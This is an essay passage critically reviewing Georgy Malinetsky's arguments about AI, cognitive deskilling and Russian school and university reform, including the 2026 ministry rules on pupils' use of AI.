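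Their account of how computers bring out the Child is roughly as follows. People can absorb only so much information, and phones supply far more, most of it useless. People stop valuing any of it and withdraw from one another, while games and videos use up their free time. AI then adds music and pictures made to suit one person's mood. They quote the economist Mikhail Delyagin, who expects digital platforms to wrap most people in a "cocoon of comfort" that leaves them no reason to develop. They don't make this point, but an AI system with an answer to everything would also suit the Child very well as the one who knows what to do.

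The article's evidence is thin. It notes that nine out of ten passengers on the Moscow metro are looking at their phones and that children's films dominate the list of the world's biggest box-office hits. One author asked about 250 first-year physics students at Moscow State University about the poet and mathematician Omar Khayyam, and none had heard of him. These observations have little to do with AI, and he had no answers from an earlier class for comparison. The article also says that social networks make schoolchildren old before their time, so that nothing pleases or interests them, which is hard to reconcile with a society of overgrown children. Berne himself valued the Child as a source of creativity and enjoyment.

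There is better evidence for the narrower claim that competent adults lose a skill when they rely on a machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth that can become cancer fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed. But it is much closer to what Malinetsky fears than a list of films is, and it concerns doctors who had learned to judge for themselves long before they used AI.

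Other members of the Russian Academy of Sciences see AI as an extension of human abilities. Semenov (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, treats each revolution in information technology as an expansion of the human personality. Andrei Rudskoy, a vice-president of the Academy, told the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026 that AI is like an artificial joint for the head and frees people from routine calculation. The Academy's St Petersburg branch (2026) reported his speech in *Academy Calls Artificial Intelligence an Endoprosthesis for the Head*.

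Six years earlier, Malinetsky and his co-authors had used almost the same image, comparing reliance on chess computers to exchanging one's own organs for prostheses that may be excellent but belong to someone else. For children, his argument is the stronger one, because a surgeon replaces a joint that has worn out, while a ten-year-old's ability to calculate hasn't developed yet.

### The intellectual cross

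Ivanov and Malinetsky extend the argument from individuals to humanity with a graph that Ivanov calls the "intellectual cross", which plots the intelligence of people and of AI against time. At first people teach AI, and then the two learn from each other as equals. After a point of no return, AI has the strategic advantage and people become its servants or slaves, if it still needs them. Ivanov and Malinetsky expect some people to side with whoever is winning, and don't expect AI to seize power by itself.

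The vertical axis is IQ. They put Nobel laureates at 140–150 and several AI systems at 150–160, so by their own numbers the lines have already crossed. Yet they maintain that AI can become a master only if people allow it, and that its natural role is that of an assistant. They rightly remark that life isn't an IQ contest, but that means IQ can't be used to predict when the point of no return will come. They give no equation for either line, although one of them has spent his career on equations for systems that change course abruptly.

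### Newton's method and trust in neural networks

Malinetsky's most mathematical argument is about whether anyone can trust a neural network. He and Ivanov contrast neural networks with ordinary software such as Windows XP, which they say had 45 million lines of code and half an error per thousand lines, or about 22,500 errors. With enough effort, programmers could in principle find and fix them all. A neural network learns its connection weights from examples, so nobody knows the weights in advance, and they say we can't correct the result if we dislike it. They recommend treating AI as we would another biological species.

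They then turn to an equation, z³ − 1 = 0. It has three solutions among the complex numbers, which one can picture as points on a plane: 1, and a pair at −½ ± (√3/2)i. Newton's method finds a solution by starting from a guess z and repeating

z → z − (z³ − 1) / (3z²)

Most guesses lead quickly to one of the three solutions. The boundary between the regions of the plane that lead to each solution is a fractal, with detail at every scale.

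The point z = −1/∛2, about −0.794, shows why. Its cube is −½, so the first step lands exactly on 0, where the formula divides by zero. A sequence that starts a tiny distance d from this point lands about 2d from 0 on the first step, then jumps to a distance of about 1/(12d²) on the second. If d is a millionth, that is about 80 billion. Each later step cuts the distance by about a third, and the direction of the jump determines which solution the sequence reaches. A start a millionth to the right of the point leads to 1. Rotating that displacement 60° upwards leads to the lower of the other two solutions, and rotating it 60° downwards leads to the upper one. Every circle around the point, however small, contains starts that lead to all three solutions.

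Ivanov and Malinetsky compare this with a pattern-recognition network. They say a slight change in the input makes the network "recognise" something else, so AI gives a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) demonstrates this sensitivity in a real network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

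But Newton's method can't show how often a network goes wrong. Any system that sorts a continuous range of inputs into categories has a boundary where a small change flips the answer, as does an examiner with a pass mark. The error rate depends on how many real inputs fall near the boundary and on whether the boundary is in the right place. For z³ − 1 = 0, the boundary is intricate but has zero area, so a randomly chosen starting point almost certainly lies inside a region where small enough changes make no difference. The example also has no wrong answers, because all three solutions are correct, and a trained network doesn't run Newton's method when it answers a question.

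The error rate varies widely between models and has to be measured. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, while the systems that reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard two years later could solve far harder ones.

The claim that nobody can correct a network is too strong. Developers usually can't find one faulty weight and repair it like a line of code, but they can train the network further and test it again. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the language model GPT-3 further on answers that people had written or ranked. In tasks where the model should have relied only on the text it was given, it made up information 41% of the time before this training and 21% afterward. The correction was partial, and a retrained network may still have faults that its developers didn't look for.

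Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov gave a better reason for caution in their 2020 article. They imagined an AI system recommending a decision that its users don't understand. The decision may save the situation, or it may lead to disaster because the system's training included no such case. They expected testing AI systems to become a common profession. The testers would have to be people who can still work out an answer for themselves.

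## His proposals and what Russia has adopted

Malinetsky wants schools to produce people who can work things out for themselves. He and Novikova ended their 2022 article with eighteen changes meant to achieve this, but did not estimate their costs or say which should come first. Russia has since adopted several of the changes in some form, but there is no sign that officials took them from him, and other critics of the reforms wanted many of the same things.

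### Exams

Malinetsky and Novikova propose abolishing the EGE. Pupils would sit exams for their school certificate in January and university entrance exams in June, and rectors would again choose their students and be accountable for their choices. The article gives no reason for these dates. The gap would presumably spare pupils from sitting both sets of exams within a month, as they did under the old system. But if every university held its exams in person in June, most applicants would again have to choose a single university. Pupils who received their certificates in January would also have little reason to attend lessons in subjects that weren't on their entrance exams.

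Russia has kept the EGE but softened it. Since 2024, school-leavers have been able to retake one subject in the same summer. A few universities have also recovered some control over admissions. Moscow State University sets its own exam in addition to the EGE, which is close to what its vice-rector Mironov asked for in 2004.

### Textbooks and lessons

The argument for common textbooks is one of the few in the programme that draw on synergetics. Malinetsky and Novikova write that uniformity at one level of a complex system makes variety possible at another, and that the simplest way to wreck a system is to introduce needless variety. If every school uses the same book, teachers can share methods and improve them together. They complain that Russian schools were teaching history from 86 books, many of them contradictory, and that the ministry had approved more than ten programmes for primary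 schools.

However, the principle leaves open which level should be uniform. Their model textbook is Andrei Kiselev's geometry, which was first published in 1892 and had more than a hundred editions. It became the standard Soviet textbook only in the 1930s, after decades of competition with other books, so its history also supports letting authors compete.

The state has moved furthest in history teaching. In September 2023, pupils in their last two years of school began using a single state history textbook by Vladimir Medinsky and Anatoly Torkunov. A 2022 law also required all schools to follow common federal programmes. Malinetsky and Novikova note that Putin had been calling for a single history textbook since 2013. Starting with history is worrying because a single textbook determines which account of recent events pupils learn, whereas the theorems are the same in every geometry textbook.

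Malinetsky and Novikova recommend basing classroom teaching on the work of the Soviet psychologist Pyotr Galperin, who held that people build up mental actions in stages. A child learning to add fractions might first cut and compare strips of paper, then explain each step aloud, and finally do the sum in his head. This theory explains the effect of copying better than anything in the articles on AI, because a pupil who gets the finished sum from a chatbot skips every stage.

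They would judge the results by written problems and oral exams, and AI has made this proposal more attractive. A teacher who questions a pupil face to face can find out in a few minutes whether he understands the homework he handed in. But examining each pupil in a class of 25 for 20 minutes takes more than eight hours per subject. The same list includes lower teaching loads, but Russia is already short of teachers.

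### Teachers and universities

Malinetsky and Novikova want teachers to have higher pay, less paperwork and more authority. They say a teacher should be able to send a disruptive pupil out of the room, give marks for behaviour and make a pupil repeat a year. They also want more men in schools because, they say, men are "known" to be the best educators. They offer no evidence for this.

The government has acted on teachers' authority and paperwork. A 2022 law limited the reports schools may demand from teachers, and in 2025 the ministry began trialling marks for behaviour in seven regions. In September 2026 it announced that it would draw up the first regulation on the status of teachers, according to a headline in Vesti (2026), the state broadcaster's news service. These measures cost much less than a large pay rise, which would probably do more to fill the vacant posts.

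In higher education, Malinetsky and Novikova want to bring back the specialist degree, a single course that usually lasts five years, as the main qualification. They call the bachelor's and master's degrees, which Russia introduced under the European agreement known as the Bologna process, a failed experiment. A few months after their article appeared, the science minister, Valery Falkov, described the Bologna system as a stage Russia had lived through. In May 2023 Putin ordered a three-year trial of a new structure at six universities. Students there take a basic course of four to six years, depending on the profession, and can follow it with a specialised one of one to three years. The new structure brings back long first degrees but keeps the master's degree as one form of the second stage. Most universities went on awarding bachelor's degrees during the trial.

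They would also judge lecturers by their students' success rather than by their articles in journals listed by the Western databases Scopus and Web of Science. In March 2022 the government suspended the requirement to publish in such journals. Russia had just invaded Ukraine and was losing access to the databases, which explains the timing better than arguments about teaching do.

Other items on the list would revive Soviet practice more directly. Students would spend part of their time working in the enterprises where they might later become managers, and most universities would have a military department.

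### Less, but better

Malinetsky's main proposal for the curriculum is that schools should teach less. He and his colleagues base this on human limits. A person making a decision can weigh no more than five to seven factors. To master a profession, whether a historian's or a nuclear plant operator's, a person has to understand and be able to use about 10,000 pages of reading, and very few people manage another 10,000. Schools should therefore concentrate on order parameters, the few ideas that govern the rest, and leave the details until somebody needs them.

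Malinetsky and Novikova give no example from a school subject, but proportionality might be one. A pupil who understands y = kx can handle prices, map scales and journeys at constant speed without learning a separate rule for each. Exponential growth might be another, since they blame much political short-sightedness on the habit of expecting effects to grow in proportion to their causes.

The figure of five to seven resembles the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, though later researchers have often put the number nearer four. How much each item contains depends on what a person already knows. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put back far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but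 had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master recognised groups of pieces he had learned from many games, while the beginner saw single pieces. A limit on attention therefore supports organising knowledge around a few ideas, but it doesn't justify postponing the details, because pupils need many examples before an idea becomes one item.

Malinetsky and colleagues give no source for the figure of 10,000 pages beyond "practice". They mention the physicist Lev Landau, who personally examined young physicists on the course of theoretical physics he wrote with Evgeny Lifshitz, and who found research posts for those who passed. That course runs to about 5,000 pages, and only a few dozen people passed. Over a five-year degree with 40 weeks of study a year, 10,000 pages comes to 50 a week, which is believable for a historian but very hard for a mathematician.

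If the figure is roughly right, it weakens Malinetsky's case for restoring the long specialist degree. He expects AI to put huge numbers of people out of their present work, and those who can't master a second 10,000 pages can't easily change profession. A broad education would protect them better.

He also proposes a new school subject, *lyudovedenie*, or "people studies". Malinetsky and colleagues argue that a person can work creatively with only five to seven others and keep track of relations with 120 to 150, so everyone depends on understanding people and cooperating with them. They think literature and history lessons teach this badly, and that Plutarch's biographies teach more about people than an endless series of wars and dates. The idea is attractive, but they don't say how teachers would assess an understanding of people, which looks very much like one of the unmeasurable "competences"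 that Malinetsky mocks.

### Who should be taught

Malinetsky and Novikova want more free specialist schools for mathematics, art, sport and other subjects. Three years later, Malinetsky and colleagues called education a privilege rather than an obligation and said it should go to those who really want it. They added that Russia isn't rich enough to educate large numbers of people for whom it has no work.

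These positions are compatible if the privilege depends on effort and not on money. But a ten-year-old's wish to study depends heavily on his parents, and a child in a school without a mathematics teacher may never discover that he likes mathematics. Selecting the willing early would therefore favour families who already have books and tutors. Russian law, by contrast, makes all eleven years of school compulsory. In October 2026, Putin objected to a similar division in connection with AI, telling teachers that Russia must not end up with an intellectual elite "taught to think" while everyone else falls behind, Vesti reported.

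### AI as an assistant

Ivanov and Malinetsky want AI to be an assistant with a clearly defined list of tasks that people may give it, but they don't supply the list, for schools or anywhere else. Malinetsky says AI should be neither a master nor a "joker", a wild card that can take any role.

They support the rule with a method that they trace to marine insurance in the fifteenth century, when merchants had to choose between risky voyages. List the N possible outcomes of a project, estimate the probability pᵢ of each and the gain or loss xᵢ it would bring, and calculate the expected value

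S = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The best project is the one with the highest S. The three ways to improve a project are to remove its worst outcomes, to make them less likely, and to change the gains and losses. Ivanov and Malinetsky warn that managers tend to leave out very bad outcomes that seem almost impossible, and they include a collapse of the education system among the outcomes to consider. But they don't estimate probabilities or losses for schools, so the formula doesn't yet support any particular policy.

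In a hypothetical example, a pupil who uses AI to get explanations gains four weeks of learning over a year, while one who uses it to copy loses ten.

| Illustrative policy | Learn with AI | No effect | Copy | S, in weeks per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 50% | 20% | 30% | −1.0 |
| Written work only in class, so no copying | 50% | 50% | 0% | +2.0 |
| An assistant that gives hints, so less copying | 50% | 40% | 10% | +1.0 |
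| Frequent oral tests, so copying costs four weeks, not ten | 50% | 20% | 30% | +0.8 |
| A ban that only the copiers ignore | 0% | 70% | 30% | −3.0 |

On these numbers, a badly enforced ban is the worst choice, because it stops the useful work and leaves the copying. If a fifth of pupils copied instead of three tenths, free use would break even, so the decision depends on the share of pupils who copy, which schools could measure. With the assistant that gives hints, the typical result is good, but one pupil in ten still falls ten weeks behind, which the average hides.

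### What schools may now do

Malinetsky and Novikova want to cut digital and distance teaching to the minimum. They also call for large studies of how computers affect children and want schools to organise teaching around the results, though they don't say schools must wait for the results. They consider a mobile phone in a pupil's hand incompatible with a lesson. Since December 2023, Russian law has barred pupils from using mobile phones in class except in an emergency.

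On AI, the education ministry has written the kind of list that Ivanov and Malinetsky leave out. Its recommendations of September 2026, which Maria Agranovich summarised in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026), start from the principle that AI should help the teacher and not replace him. The rules for pupils depend on their age:

| School year | Use of AI by pupils |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Only with the teacher's help |
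| 5–9 | With permission, to find and organise information, explain difficult ideas, make visual material and test hypotheses |
| 10–11 | Also for projects and research, including data analysis, forecasting models and automated calculation |

Pupils may not use AI in exams or in tasks that test their own knowledge, and they may not hand in a text written entirely by AI as their own. A teacher can also restrict it in exercises meant to train analysis, argument or creative thinking, as Vesti reported. Teachers must check and label everything AI produces for them, tell parents that they use it, and keep pupils' personal data and marks out of AI tools. The teacher makes the final decision and remains responsible.

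All this is close to Malinetsky's rule in principle, but the list of permitted uses is so long that it restricts AI only weakly. Teachers may use AI to prepare lesson notes, tests and videos, to analyse pupils' progress, and to model conflicts and suggest ways to resolve them. Resolving conflicts takes the kind of understanding of people that he wants schools to teach. AI may also explain difficult ideas to an eleven-year-old, which he would leave to a teacher.

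In November 2026 the education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, said the ministry planned to present a national neural network for education by the end of the school year (RIA Novosti, 2026). Alexei Morozov, the teacher of the year, proposed the idea. Kravtsov promised that the network would be safe for children and use proven teaching methods, and said that nothing like it existed anywhere in the world. Proven methods are a good start, but one that works for a teacher may fail in a chatbot, so the network needs its own trial, with an exam afterwards.

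Ivanov and Malinetsky might not object to a Russian model as such. They quote, with apparent approval, a recommendation that Russia build its own large models and adapt smaller ones, with 10–20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to particular sectors. The list of sectors includes industry, health care, finance and government, but not schools.

Universities have been more permissive. In 2023, Moscow City University announced that students could use AI in their final theses, while many universities elsewhere were still trying to detect its use.

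### The case for teaching with AI

The strongest practical reason to teach with AI is that pupils already use it. Kravtsov told Vesti that he and German Gref had given an open lesson to pupils from years 5 to 7 and asked who used AI. Nearly all of them did, mostly an American model. One lesson isn't a survey, but the true share is probably not small. The joint lesson also shows that the ministry is not very concerned about Malinetsky's question of what Gref has to do with education.

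A school that bans AI from its classrooms can't stop children from using it at home. If teachers never discuss it, children will learn to use it from each other, and the quickest thing for them to teach is how to get the answer. Kravtsov made a similar distinction a few days later, saying that uncontrolled use leads to copying and degrades education, while justified use alongside a teacher raises its quality, RIA Novosti reported. The trials of AI tutors give this some support, since the results depended heavily on whether the system gave pupils answers or hints.

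Even Malinetsky might like one exercise in the official recommendations, in which pupils look for the mistake in an AI system's answer, since they can't find it without knowing the subject. But as the systems improve, teachers will more often have to add the mistakes themselves.

AI could also help the children whom the present system serves worst. Patient AI explanations at home help families who can't afford a private tutor more than those who can. The ministry expects teachers to use AI to adapt materials for pupils with disabilities, which takes a long time by hand. The expert Koval told RIA Novosti that the national network would free teachers from routine work. Sberbank's developers promised much the same for their platform, but fewer than half of the teachers in their trial noticed that it saved them time.

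Putin has argued both for and against using AI in education. In October he warned that pupils who press a button for the right answer never train their own "neural networks", and said that those who didn't use AI had done better in olympiads and other contests, according to Vesti. He gave no figures, and pupils who win olympiads may simply need less help. In November he called for a new "didactics of the 21st century", a theory of what to teach, why and how, and said that AI should bring out each person's talent and not let the intellect fade, Vesti reported. Malinetsky would agree about the danger but would object to giving a machine much of a role in developing talent.
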